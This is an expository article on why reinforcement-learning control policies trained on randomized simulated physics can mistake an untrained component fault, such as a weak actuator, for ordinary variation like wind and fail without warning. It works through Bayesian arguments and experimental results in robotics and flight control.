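# Why reinforcement-learning policies trained on varied conditions can still fail silently when a component breaks

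## How policies are trained on varied conditions, and what a broken part changes

Reinforcement learning trains a control program by trial and error. The program acts, a numerical score records how well it did, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high scores more likely. Engineers use it for drones, walking robots and robot arms, and researchers are trying it on spacecraft and aircraft. Most of the training takes place in simulation, where crashes damage no hardware. Engineers also vary the simulated physics, with heavier and lighter machines or slippery and rough ground, to prepare the program for a real machine whose exact properties nobody knows, and this often works.

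A weak motor or a damaged wing changes how a machine moves. A policy trained on varied physics may respond as if this were ordinary variation, such as a heavier load or a gust of wind, and keep applying the wrong correction without signaling a fault. But there is also evidence that varied training helps policies cope with some breakages.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

In *MAVEN*, for example, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a four-rotor drone to fly through a series of waypoints. The drone's *state* is its position, velocity, attitude (how it is tilted and turned) and rate of rotation at one instant. The control program works from an *observation*, which here consists of the velocity, attitude and relative positions of the next few waypoints. An *action* is a command, in this case a throttle setting and a set of desired rotation rates. The *reward* is a number that the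 simulator computes at every time step. Here it is the sum of progress towards the next waypoint, a penalty for abrupt changes of command, and a large fixed penalty for flying out of the permitted space, which also ends the run. An *episode* is one run from start to finish.

The *policy* is the learned function that turns measurements, and sometimes their recent history, into control commands. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights to maximise the expected return,

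$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

The drone's acceleration is $\dot{v} = \frac{1}{m}Ru + g$, where $u$ is the thrust, $R$ is the attitude that sets the thrust's direction, $m$ is the mass, and $g$ is gravity. The observation includes velocity and attitude, but not the mass or the thrust the rotors actually deliver. Mass and delivered thrust are *hidden conditions*, properties of the machine or its surroundings that affect motion but that no sensor measures directly.

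### Domain randomization

In *domain randomization*, the policy trains in many simulated copies of a system, each with physical properties drawn at random from chosen ranges. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) describes this method for a robot arm that pushes a puck across a table. The engineers list the properties they are unsure of, such as the mass of each arm segment, the damping of each joint, the friction of the puck and the height of the table (95 numbers in all), and choose a range for each. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws one value per property. The values stay fixed until the episode ends, except for the measurement noise and the time between commands, which vary at every step. Each episode lasts 100 control steps, about four seconds, and the learning algorithm keeps adjusting the policy's weights across episodes.

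Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review of the field, write the goal as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $\xi$ for one set of physical properties, and $p(\xi)$ for the distribution from which the simulator draws them. The best policy has the highest average return over all the copies. It can do poorly under rare conditions if that improves its results enough elsewhere. Conditions that $p(\xi)$ never produces don't count toward the average, so no reward or penalty has directly shaped what the policy does under them.

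The *training range* is the set of conditions that training could produce, and conditions outside it are *out of distribution*. *SSR* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, gives typical ranges: motor strength from 0.8 to 1.2 times the default, ground friction from 0.2 to 1.25, from 2 kg less to 12.5 kg more mass on the robot's base, and command delays of up to two control steps. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes the working assumption that the policy will be able to perform if the chosen ranges cover the true conditions.

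Policies trained without randomization can work in simulation but fail on a physical robot. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026) describes the Ultra Mobility Vehicle, a bicycle robot that rides mountain-bike trails by itself. Jenelten and colleagues trained one policy with all randomization and sensor noise switched off and compared it with a policy trained the usual way. The two performed similarly in simulation. The unrandomized policy survived 88 to 97 per cent of runs, depending on the difficulty of the terrain, against 78 to 94 per cent for the other, and rode slightly slower. On the physical robot, policies trained without randomization caused strong vibrations and the robot fell immediately. Jenelten and colleagues do not report the number of falls, and because they removed sensor noise and varied physics together, the comparison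 does not show how much each matters. Randomization also does not completely close the gap between simulation and reality. On an indoor obstacle course, a randomized policy succeeded in 99 per cent of simulated runs and in 8 of 10 real ones.

*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training on a wider range of conditions covers larger errors in the simulator but makes the learning problem harder and can make the policy more conservative. *GzDRL* (2026) measured the effect in a mild case, a simulated drone balancing an inverted pendulum, with mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10 per cent. During training, the randomized policy scored about 398, compared with 428 for a policy trained on fixed physics. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied physics, the randomized policy scored 643 and the fixed-physics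 policy 440, though both scores varied widely from episode to episode.

### Policies with and without memory

A policy without memory bases each command on the current measurements alone. If those measurements do not reveal the hidden conditions, the policy has to use one compromise behaviour for all of them. According to *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025), when a drone policy of this kind meets a situation that is dangerous for weakly powered drones, it has to take the action that would save them, even if the drone it is flying has power to spare.

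Sometimes no compromise works in every condition unless the controller has memory. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A system with a single number $x$ as its state evolves as $x_{t+1} = ax_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is the command and the hidden condition $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, $x$ grows without limit in both cases. A memoryless linear controller $u_t = kx_t$ turns the system into $x_{t+1} = (a+k)x_t$, which settles only if $a+k$ lies between −1 and 1. That requires a negative $k$ for $a = 1.1$ and a positive one for $a = -1.1$, so no single $k$ works for both. The controller $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which uses only the previous state, stabilizes both. Successive states tend to keep the same sign when $a$ is positive and to alternate when $a$ is negative. The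 previous state therefore carries information about $a$ that the current state lacks, and the same rule counteracts the growth in both cases.

An *adaptive policy* uses recent history to infer hidden conditions and changes its behaviour to suit them, with its weights fixed. The puck-pushing policy of *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* is a recurrent network, which has an internal memory that it updates at every step from past states and actions. Eschmann and colleagues trained 1,000 policies for 1,000 different simulated drones, then trained one small recurrent network to imitate them all. That network flew ten real drones weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg, adjusting to each within milliseconds. Its training never required it to output a drone's mass or motor strength, only to pick up whatever affects the right command, such as the ratio of thrust to weight.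 Zhou and colleagues use a separate network that turns recent flight data into a probability distribution over a few numbers summarising the hidden conditions.

### Component faults

A *component fault* is a break or degradation of a part. *CAPABLE* (2026), a study of robot arms with failing joints, gives the general form. In a healthy machine the next state follows from the current state and action with probability $p_0(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. A fault $f$ replaces this with $p_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the policy does not observe $f$. Most faults fall under one of these headings:

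| Fault | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost power | The part delivers a fraction of the command, or nothing | A chipped propeller, a limp leg joint |
| Locked or stuck part | The part stays in one position, or keeps pushing, whatever the command | A jammed rudder, a seized knee |
| Added delay | Commands take effect late | A failing communication link |
| Biased or stuck sensor | The measurement has a constant offset, or stops changing | A gyroscope that reports rotation at rest |
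| Structural damage | Mass, balance or aerodynamic forces change | A missing wing tip |

Simple formulas cover many motor and thruster faults. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026), which studies a floating platform with eight thrusters, writes the applied command as $u^{\text{applied}} = s\,u + \delta$. A partly blocked thruster has a scale $s$ between 0 and 1 and no offset $\delta$. A dead thruster has $s = 0$, and a valve jammed open adds a constant unwanted thrust $\delta$. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a review that includes satellite control, also combines lost effectiveness with an added bias. For aircraft, *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an aileron or rudder that sticks at some fraction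 of its full deflection and stops responding to commands. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) cuts power to single leg joints of a walking robot.

All of these studies deliberately add faults to the problem, and any fault included in training is part of the training range. A fault left out of training can fall outside that range in three ways.

**A familiar property takes a more extreme value.** If training varied motor strength between 0.8 and 1.2 of the default, a motor at 0.3 is far outside that range. Performance may decline gradually or collapse. Under the controller $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$, a small change in $a$ can cause instability, because the system is stable only while $a$ stays between −1.21 and 1.21. At $a = 1.1$ the state shrinks by about 15 per cent a step in the long run. At $a = 1.3$ it grows by about 11 per cent a step, although the controller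 still applies the same rule.

**A broken part can change the form of the equations.** Randomization varies a fixed list of numbers in the simulator's equations but leaves their form the same. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) points out that simplified motor models leave out real effects, such as friction that changes with speed in complicated ways, and that no setting of the available numbers will produce them. Those effects occur even in healthy motors. A jammed rudder differs more from the model, because its position no longer depends on the command. If training only multiplies commands by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, it can't reproduce a rudder stuck at half deflection, and no factor outside that range would either.

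**Parts often break in the middle of an episode.** Muratore and colleagues found, however, that the most common practice was to draw new properties only once per episode, which had no rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing them at every step would make the training signal much noisier and usually means rebuilding the simulation each time. At the time of their review, they knew of no work in which an event triggered the change. The bicycle robot's training included sudden shoves during a run, but these were temporary, unlike a broken part. Its friction and mass values were fixed when the simulator started. An adaptive policy trained this way has experience with many different machines, but it has never had to revise its estimate because a machine's properties changed during an episode.

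A single fault can take more than one route: a rudder that jams in flight changes the equations, and does so mid-episode.

### Silent failure

*EqC* (2026), a paper on detecting failures in robot arms, distinguishes leaving the training range from failing. An adaptable policy may handle an unfamiliar scene well, while runs under ordinary conditions often fail because an object slips or small errors build up. A *silent failure* is a failure during which the system gives no sign that it is outside the conditions it can handle. "Silent" refers to the system's own signals, so even a loud crash counts if the system gave no warning beforehand. An ordinary policy is prone to silent failure because it returns a command for every input and has no output that means "these conditions are unfamiliar" unless its designers add one.

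*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine-learning systems, included a section on what happens when the conditions of use differ from those of training. It warned that systems may then perform badly and also "wrongly assume that their performance is good", and that safety checks built on trained components may "fail silently and unpredictably". It called for systems that often perform well under new conditions and can detect when they are performing badly, so that they can act cautiously or ask for help. It gave little evidence by present standards. Its examples were a speech recogniser that was confident in its errors on noisy recordings and a hypothetical program that overloads a power grid because it wrongly detects a shortage. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes failures outside the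 training distribution that can arise "abruptly and without clear warning".

The worry about broken parts is a chain of four claims: the fault produces measurements that resemble an ordinary condition, the policy acts as if that condition were the cause (*misattribution*), the action does harm, and no alarm sounds. Different kinds of evidence bear on different claims. A mathematical argument can prove that misattribution follows from stated assumptions, but not how often real machines satisfy them. *Fault injection*, which means deliberately causing a fault to test the response, can be repeated thousands of times in a simulator with the cause known, although the bicycle robot is a reason to be cautious about simulated scores. A simulated crash also doesn't establish misattribution, because the damage may have left no command that could have saved the machine. Measurements inside a network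 can help distinguish misattribution from this lack of control, but only for that network. Trials on real machines remove the doubt about the simulator but allow far fewer runs. Aircraft accidents involve real breakages with real consequences, but mostly with human pilots or hand-designed controllers, so they bear on learned policies only by analogy. Tests of *monitors*, separate programs that watch for abnormal behaviour, can show whether a warning was possible, but they reveal little about why the policy went wrong.

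## Theory: why a fault can look like an ordinary condition

Even a well-trained policy can mistake a fault for an ordinary condition. Theorists define an ideal adaptive policy as one that draws every conclusion justified by its training conditions and the measurements so far, then acts on those conclusions as well as possible. This policy can still mistake a weak motor for a headwind, and when it does, more training under the same conditions will not correct the error.

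### The ideal adaptive policy

As before, the simulator draws a hidden condition $\xi$ from $p(\xi)$ once per episode, and the policy has only the history $h$ of past measurements and commands. Bayes' rule turns that history into a *posterior*, the probability of each possible hidden condition after seeing the data:

$$p(\xi \mid h) = \frac{p(h \mid \xi)\,p(\xi)}{p(h)} \;\propto\; p(h \mid \xi)\,p(\xi).$$

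The likelihood $p(h \mid \xi)$ is how probable the measured history would have been under condition $\xi$. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) write it as a product over time steps, with one term $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t, \xi)$ for each measured change of state. The prior $p(\xi)$ here is the distribution that the engineers chose for the simulator. The denominator $p(h)$ is the same for every $\xi$ and makes the probabilities add up to one.

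The ideal policy then picks the action with the highest expected return under the posterior:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi \mid h)}\left[\text{return} \mid h, a, \xi\right].$$

The return includes any later gains from information the action reveals. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) point out in *VariBAD* that such a policy explores only as far as doing so raises its expected return. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a review of methods for training adaptive policies, that the current state and the posterior are all the policy needs from its history to choose the best action. No other policy has a higher average return over the randomized simulations, so training a policy with memory pushes it towards this ideal.

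If training never produced a motor below 0.8 of its normal strength, then the prior $p(\xi)$ is zero for a motor at 0.6. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so the posterior probability of the true condition stays zero however many readings the policy receives. This is correct behaviour by the standard of the training score, because a policy that stayed cautious in case of weaker motors would score lower in every training episode and never benefit from its caution.

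The formula also assumes that $\xi$ stays fixed for the whole episode. When a part breaks midway, the readings from before the break still count in full, and cancelling them can take about as many readings from the broken machine. An ideal policy trained only on episodes with fixed conditions may therefore be slow to recognise a change in motor strength, even if training included the new strength.

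### Where the posterior goes when the truth is missing

Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when no setting of its parameters generates the data. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk, in 1966, with the first study of what happens to the posterior in that case as data accumulate. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains the result through an observer who considers only two possibilities, A and B, when the truth is C. Each reading $x$ multiplies the odds of A against B by $f_A(x)/f_B(x)$, the ratio of the probabilities that A and B gave to that reading. Over $n$ readings, the average logarithm of these ratios settles down, and

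$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{p(B \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} \;\to\; D(f_C \,\|\, f_B) - D(f_C \,\|\, f_A).$$

Here $D(f \,\|\, g) = \mathbb{E}_f[\log f(x)/g(x)]$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse $g$ predicts data from $f$ than $f$ itself does. If A predicts the data even slightly better than B, the right-hand side is positive and the odds for A grow exponentially. The observer becomes practically certain of A, even if A describes the data poorly.

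*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves the same kind of result for much larger families of models. The posterior concentrates near the points in the prior's support that minimise the divergence from the truth. For a policy trained on a range of conditions, it concentrates near the condition in that range whose predictions come closest to what the broken machine does.

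The certainty can also arise by chance. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes an observer who assumes that a 0-or-1 outcome has probability either 0.2 or 0.8. If the outcome is actually the toss of a fair coin, both assumptions are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. In 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by ten or more over a third of the time, and a difference of ten gives odds of $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, in favour of one of the two assumptions.

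In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) explains that when a model is wrong, the spread of the posterior is no longer a trustworthy measure of uncertainty, because it depends on the shape of the model and not on how much the estimate really varies. Collecting more data generally does not help, although it does gradually correct a prior that gives the wrong weights to possible conditions. So later readings can correct an engineer's misjudgment of how common heavy payloads are, but they cannot make up for leaving weak motors out of the simulator altogether.

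These theorems describe what happens in the limit of many readings, and the simplest versions assume that the readings are independent. A drone gets perhaps a few hundred readings before it hits the ground, and each depends on the last. How fast the posterior settles and how wrong the resulting command is both depend on the machine.

### An illustrative example: wind or a weak actuator

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A vehicle's acceleration is

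$$y = b\,u + d,$$

where $u$ is the command, $b$ is the strength of the actuator and $d$ is the push of the wind. Training drew $b$ from $[0.8, 1.2]$ and $d$ from $[-2, 2]$. The task is to hold $y$ at 10. With a healthy actuator ($b = 1$) in still air ($d = 0$), the right command is $u = 10$.

A fault now cuts $b$ to 0.6. The air is still calm, so $u = 10$ produces an acceleration of 6. The only explanation in the training range that satisfies $10b + d = 6$ is $b = 0.8$ with $d = -2$, the weakest actuator in the strongest headwind. Under that explanation, the right command is $u = (10 + 2)/0.8 = 15$, but on the real vehicle this command produces an acceleration of $0.6 \times 15 = 9$ instead of the intended 10.

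The false explanation helps somewhat, because 9 is much closer than 6 to the target of 10. But reaching 10 would take a command of about 16.7, which the ideal policy will not find.

| Explanation | In the training range? | $y$ at $u=5$ | $y$ at $u=10$ | $y$ at $u=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=0.6,\ d=0$ (the truth) | No | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| $b=0.8,\ d=-2$ | Yes | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| $b=0.9,\ d=-2$ | Yes | 2.5 | 7 | 11.5 |

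At $u = 15$ the false explanation no longer fits. It predicts 10 and the vehicle delivers 9. One might expect the policy to drop the explanation, but no condition in the training range predicts anything below 10 at this command, so there is nothing better to move to. Suppose the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 1, and ten readings at $u = 15$ average 9. For noise of this kind, each reading contributes half the difference in squared errors to the logarithm of the odds. Against $b = 0.9$, $d = -2$, which is off by 2.5, the false explanation gains

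$$10 \times \frac{2.5^2 - 1^2}{2} = 26.25,$$

and $e^{26.25}$ is about 250 billion. The readings favour the false explanation over that alternative by 250 billion to one. If every condition in the range started out equally likely, the posterior average now sits at about $b = 0.805$ and $d = -1.92$, jammed into the corner of the range.

If training had given the true explanation any probability, the same ten readings would favour it over the false one by $e^5$, or about 150 to one. The 250 billion is only the ratio between one wrong explanation and a worse one. Closer neighbours, such as $b = 0.81$ with $d = -2$, fit worse by a far smaller margin.

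The *residual*, the difference between what the model predicted and what the sensors measured, does show a sign of trouble. It is consistently about $-1$, which over ten readings is about three times what noise would usually produce. In Bayes' rule, the denominator $p(h)$ is the probability of the whole history averaged over everything that training could produce, and it drops when no condition in the training range explains the data well. But $p(h)$ is the same for every candidate condition, so it cancels out and does not affect the ideal policy's choice of action.

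Widening the wind range to make the policy more robust to wind also made the fault harder to detect. Had training limited the wind to between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the best available explanation at $u = 10$ would have predicted 7.5 against a measured 6, a much more visible mismatch. Widening the actuator range down to 0.5 instead would have included the fault among the conditions that the policy can recognise.

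### The policy's commands choose the data

The textbook version of Berk's result assumes an observer who doesn't influence the data, whereas a control policy generates its own data by acting. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study this second case for economic decision-makers, such as a seller who sets prices and learns about demand from the resulting sales. The learner repeatedly acts, observes a consequence and updates by Bayes' rule, but the prior excludes the truth. They show that the posterior eventually concentrates on the models closest to the truth given how often the learner has taken each action. Different patterns of action therefore lead to different wrong conclusions, which in turn determine the next actions. The actions do not always converge.

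In the wind example, the explanation and the action settle. The explanation "$b = 0.8$, $d = -2$" leads the policy to choose $u = 15$, and when only conditions in the range are considered, readings taken at $u = 15$ lead to the same explanation.

This is harder to see when the task is gentler. Suppose the fault is the same but the target is $y = 2$ instead of 10. The policy can settle at $u = 3.33$, which gives exactly 2 on the broken vehicle, while the posterior concentrates on $b = 0.8$ and $d = -0.67$, which also predicts exactly 2. The vehicle meets its target and the residual is zero, but the estimate is still wrong and will produce a wrong command as soon as the task requires a stronger push.

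The theorem of Esponda and colleagues does not transfer directly to robots. In their setting, the consequence depends only on the current action, whereas a drone's next state also depends on its current speed and orientation. They also assume that the learner's models could have produced every observation, even if only rarely. The general point still holds. If a policy has settled into a narrow set of commands, long experience with them may reveal little about how the machine will respond to others.

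### When the data can separate a fault from wind

A condition is *identifiable* from some data if different values of it would have produced different data. At $u = 10$, the weak actuator and the headwind both give 6, so no number of readings at that command can distinguish them. Readings at two different commands are enough, because wind shifts the whole line of acceleration against command up or down without changing its slope. Without noise, increasing $u$ from 5 to 10 raises the real acceleration from 3 to 6, a slope of $3/5 = 0.6$.

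With noise, five readings at $u = 5$ and five at $u = 15$ would favour the fault over the headwind by about 150 to one, whereas ten readings at $u = 10$ would favour neither. This helps only a policy that considers the fault as a possible condition. The ideal policy in the example does not, so the closest condition in its range is still $b = 0.8$, $d = -2$, which matches the fault exactly at $u = 10$ but predicts too little at $u = 5$ and too much at $u = 15$. A separate monitor could detect this pattern of errors, and some engineers design commands to reveal faults in this way.

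In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) distinguished faults from ordinary conditions on simulated robot arms. They added a correcting program to large pre-trained policies that work from camera images, without changing the policies. After each short batch of commands, the program calculates what command a healthy arm would have needed to produce the observed motion. With a half-strength actuator, this figure is half the command sent. A steady push adds a constant, and a heavy payload adds a constant only while the gripper holds the object. For each direction of motion, the program compares three explanations: nothing has changed, the arm scales and shifts every command, or the arm's response depends on its position and recent movement.

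When Zhang and colleagues cut the arm's response to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 of normal, the program's estimate reached the true value within four to six batches. This was possible because the arm's ordinary work varies the commands enough to reveal the slope, and because the prior on the slope is a bell curve centred on a healthy arm, with no cut-off, so a value of 0.3 starts out improbable but not impossible. The program also benefited from being able to conclude that nothing had changed. Under random noise in the executed motions, an uncorrected policy succeeded in 58.9 per cent of runs. A version of the program that could only scale and shift the commands tried to correct for the noise and lowered this to 50.9 per cent, while the full program raised it to 62.8 per cent.

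Mistaking a fault for an ordinary condition is sometimes harmless. In *Learning a System-ID Embedding Space for Domain Specialization with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Preiss, Hausman and Sukhatme (2018) simulated a point mass with acceleration $g\,a/m$, where $a$ is the command, $g$ the strength of the actuator and $m$ the mass. Halving $g$ has the same effect as doubling $m$, and no experiment with this system can distinguish the two. But the right command depends only on the ratio $g/m$, so a policy does no worse if it mistakes a weak motor for a heavy load. They therefore trained a network to give all pairs of $g$ and $m$ with the same ratio nearly the same internal description. They also rewarded the policy for moving in ways that make the hidden condition easier to estimate, but saw no significant effect.

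An ambiguity is harmful only if the explanations it leaves open require different commands, now or later. Confusing wind with a weak actuator can be harmful because the correction for wind is constant, while the correction for a weak actuator grows with the size of the demand.

The same question applies to any program meant to report its own uncertainty. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) examines groups of models that predict what a robot's camera will see next and whose disagreement serves as a measure of doubt. When the models plan ahead from a single image, their input contains no information about a change in the physics, so each model predicts what it would have predicted in the unchanged world and the disagreement stays the same. A simple comparison of each prediction with the next measurement did respond to physical changes. The paper recommends first checking whether the inputs contain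 the necessary information.

### How Rapid Motor Adaptation estimates conditions

Nobody can compute the exact posterior except in small problems. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) describes the usual substitute, a network that learns to approximate the posterior from recent history. The best-known design for walking robots is Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which Kumar, Fu and colleagues describe in *RMA* (2021). It is trained in two phases, both in simulation.

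In the first phase, the simulator gives the policy the true conditions as 17 numbers: the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of the robot's twelve motors, the friction, and the height of the ground under the feet. One network compresses these into eight numbers, $z$. A second network, the base policy, takes $z$, the robot's current state and its previous command, and returns a target angle for each joint. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so the eight numbers come to describe how the robot should change its behaviour and need not correspond to any physical property.

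On a real robot nobody can supply the 17 numbers. In the second phase, another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate $z$ from the last 50 steps of states and commands, which cover half a second. Since the simulator knows the right answer, the module can learn from examples, by minimising the squared error

$$\|\hat z - z\|^2,$$

where $\hat z$ is its estimate. The practice histories come from a simulated robot that is itself walking on the module's imperfect estimates, so they include stumbles as well as smooth walking. On the real robot the base policy runs 100 times a second and the module refreshes its estimate ten times a second.

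To minimise squared error, the module should output the average of $z$ over the training conditions, weighted by their posterior probabilities given the history. If two conditions are equally probable and correspond to values of 1 and 3, the best output is 2. The module does not indicate how widely the possible values spread around this average, and it cannot signal that no training condition fits the history. It outputs eight numbers for any history, and the base policy acts on them.

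Kumar and colleagues write that, for this to work, the situations in training should cover what the robot will meet in the real world. They accept that some properties have identical effects on the measurements, but argue that the estimate does not have to be true as long as it leads to the right action. This argument is good for ordinary variation. In simulated tests, RMA succeeded in 73.5 per cent of runs, compared with 76.2 per cent for a policy that received the true conditions and 56.5 per cent for one that tried to estimate the physical properties themselves. The simulator also redrew the conditions during episodes, on average once every 250 steps in training, so RMA had practice with sudden changes that most policies of its time lacked.

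RMA's training kept motor strength between 0.90 and 1.10 of normal, and its tests went only from 0.88 to 1.22. A motor at half strength is far outside both ranges. The payload, which also makes a leg sag, varied much more widely, from nothing to 6 kg on a robot that weighs 12 kg. If one weak motor produces half a second of history resembling that of an off-centre load, squared-error training tends to make the module output the numbers for a load. Whether the two histories are similar enough for this to happen has to be tested, because it can't be determined from RMA's design.

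Zhang and colleagues built an RMA-style module for their simulated arms and compared it with their own program, which provides explicit explanations, on one of the pre-trained policies. Over a range of hidden changes, including weak joints and heavy payloads, the policy succeeded in 33.0 per cent of runs without help, 44.8 per cent with the module and 69.6 per cent with their program. On a separate test that combined extra joint friction with errors in compensating for gravity, success stayed at 6.7 per cent with the module but rose to 55.0 per cent with their program. When nothing had changed, the module lowered success from 95 per cent to 90. The module's overall gain of about 12 points is evidence against the strongest form of the theory, that a network trained on a limited set of conditions should be useless under any others.

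### The warning in VariBAD

Zintgraf and colleagues designed VariBAD to approximate the ideal policy closely, and it gives the policy an explicit measure of uncertainty. A recurrent network reads the history and outputs a mean and a spread for a small set of numbers describing the current conditions, and the policy receives both. During training, another network, the decoder, uses those numbers to predict past and future states and rewards, which forces them to carry useful information. In a small grid world with a hidden goal, the policy searched the unvisited squares systematically, much as the ideal policy would, and the spread fell almost to zero once it found the goal.

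In the paper's closing discussion, Zintgraf and colleagues expect that on tasks unlike those in training, "the inference procedure will be wrong" and the policy "will not be able to interpret a changed posterior". Even if the recurrent network responded to a fault by widening the posterior, the policy would not have been trained to act on one that wide. They suggest that more training might be necessary in such cases. They also point out that the decoder, which is not used after training, could show how wrong the predictions are and so hint that the system is out of distribution. They propose all this as future work and did not test it.

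### Where trained networks depart from the ideal

The argument so far assumes that a trained policy behaves like the ideal one, and there is good evidence for this inside the training range. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) explains why this happens. During training, each history appears with its possible conditions in the proportions given by Bayes' rule, so a network that learns to do well on this data comes to behave as if it held a probabilistic model. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on simple prediction and gambling tasks for which they could compute the ideal. The trained networks behaved like the ideal agents and had a similar computational structure, in that one could approximately simulate the other.

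Outside the training range, the reason for the match disappears, and the output depends on weights that training adjusted for other purposes.

Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, gives the clearest measurements of how trained networks handle conditions that were rare or absent in training. Recurrent networks saw a series of inputs and outputs from an unknown linear rule and had to predict the next output. The rule changed every episode, and Rabinowitz measured its strength in each direction by its singular values. The trained networks picked up rules of ordinary strength quickly. They progressively underestimated the strength of rules stronger than 95 per cent of those in training, but handled rules weaker than any in training as well as those within the training range.

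In both experiments, the networks behaved differently from an ideal learner. In the experiment with weaker rules, the strengths in training had a hard lower limit, so an ideal learner would give anything below that limit a probability of zero and could never settle on the right answer, but the networks did. The unusually strong rules were rare in training but not impossible. Rabinowitz's formula for the ideal learner would have found their strength within a few examples, but the networks fell short. A weak actuator's strength is also below the training range, so some policies may handle a moderate loss of power better than the Bayesian argument predicts. However, the networks in these experiments were only making predictions, not controlling a machine.

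Rabinowitz got a starker result in a second experiment, where networks learned to predict wavy curves made up of three particular frequencies. When a new curve contained other frequencies, the networks did not fit those frequencies at all. The new curves differed from the training curves in kind, not only in degree, somewhat as a jammed rudder differs from a weak one.

Studies of transformers, the type of network behind large language models, also find that the Bayesian account holds only in part. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) reports that when the prior leaves out the true function, predictions tend to converge to incorrect solutions, as the account predicts. On data from outside the prior's support, the networks also behaved less reliably and less predictably. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that transformers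 track the Bayesian answer on the families of functions they were trained on and depart from it on others.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a more favourable tendency in transformers trained on a limited set of tasks. In one mode, they acted as if the prior covered the whole space from which those tasks were drawn. A policy that generalised this way could handle machines that fall between those it saw in training, but not necessarily machines outside the simulator's range. If the simulator draws motor strength from 0.8 to 1.2, the whole space still contains no motor weaker than 0.8.

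An untrained fault can therefore cause a failure through misattribution or through uncontrolled extrapolation. In the wind example, a policy that misattributes the fault commands $u = 15$, which would be sensible in a headwind. A network that extrapolates might instead estimate $b = 0.6$, although training never included that value, and reach the target. Or it might overshoot to $b = 0.4$, command $u = 25$ and produce an acceleration of 15. RMA's module could do either, because its last layer is linear and nothing confines the eight numbers to values that occurred in training.

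A crash caused by misattribution may look the same from the outside as one caused by uncontrolled extrapolation, but the network's internal estimate and its command differ. After misattribution, both match what the policy produces under some ordinary condition, which an investigator could identify and reproduce in the simulator. After uncontrolled extrapolation, the estimate may be one that no training condition produced, and the command may not be right for any machine.

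## Theory: how a wrong explanation leads to a dangerous action

The harm from misattribution depends on how badly the right action for an ordinary condition serves the broken machine. Let $C(f, a)$ be the cost of taking action $a$ under fault $f$. If $a_o$ is the best action for the ordinary condition and $a_f$ the best action for the fault, then confusing the two costs

$$C(f, a_o) - C(f, a_f).$$

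The difference is zero if both conditions call for the same action, or if every action ends in the same crash. It is large when a safe action exists but the policy takes another that is safe only on a healthy machine.

*Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) tested controllers on a simulated Cessna Citation business jet with six faults, after training them only on the healthy aircraft, without randomized physics. In one test, the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, became 70 per cent less effective. The controller more than doubled its aileron commands, and the aircraft rolled almost as before. In another, damage to the tail made the elevator, which raises and lowers the nose, 70 per cent less effective. The controller quadrupled the elevator's deflection, but the nose still rose too slowly and the aircraft fell well short of its target altitude.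 Larger commands were the right response in both tests, and the aircraft stayed stable under all six faults, but other machines and other faults leave less room for error.

### Four ways to do harm

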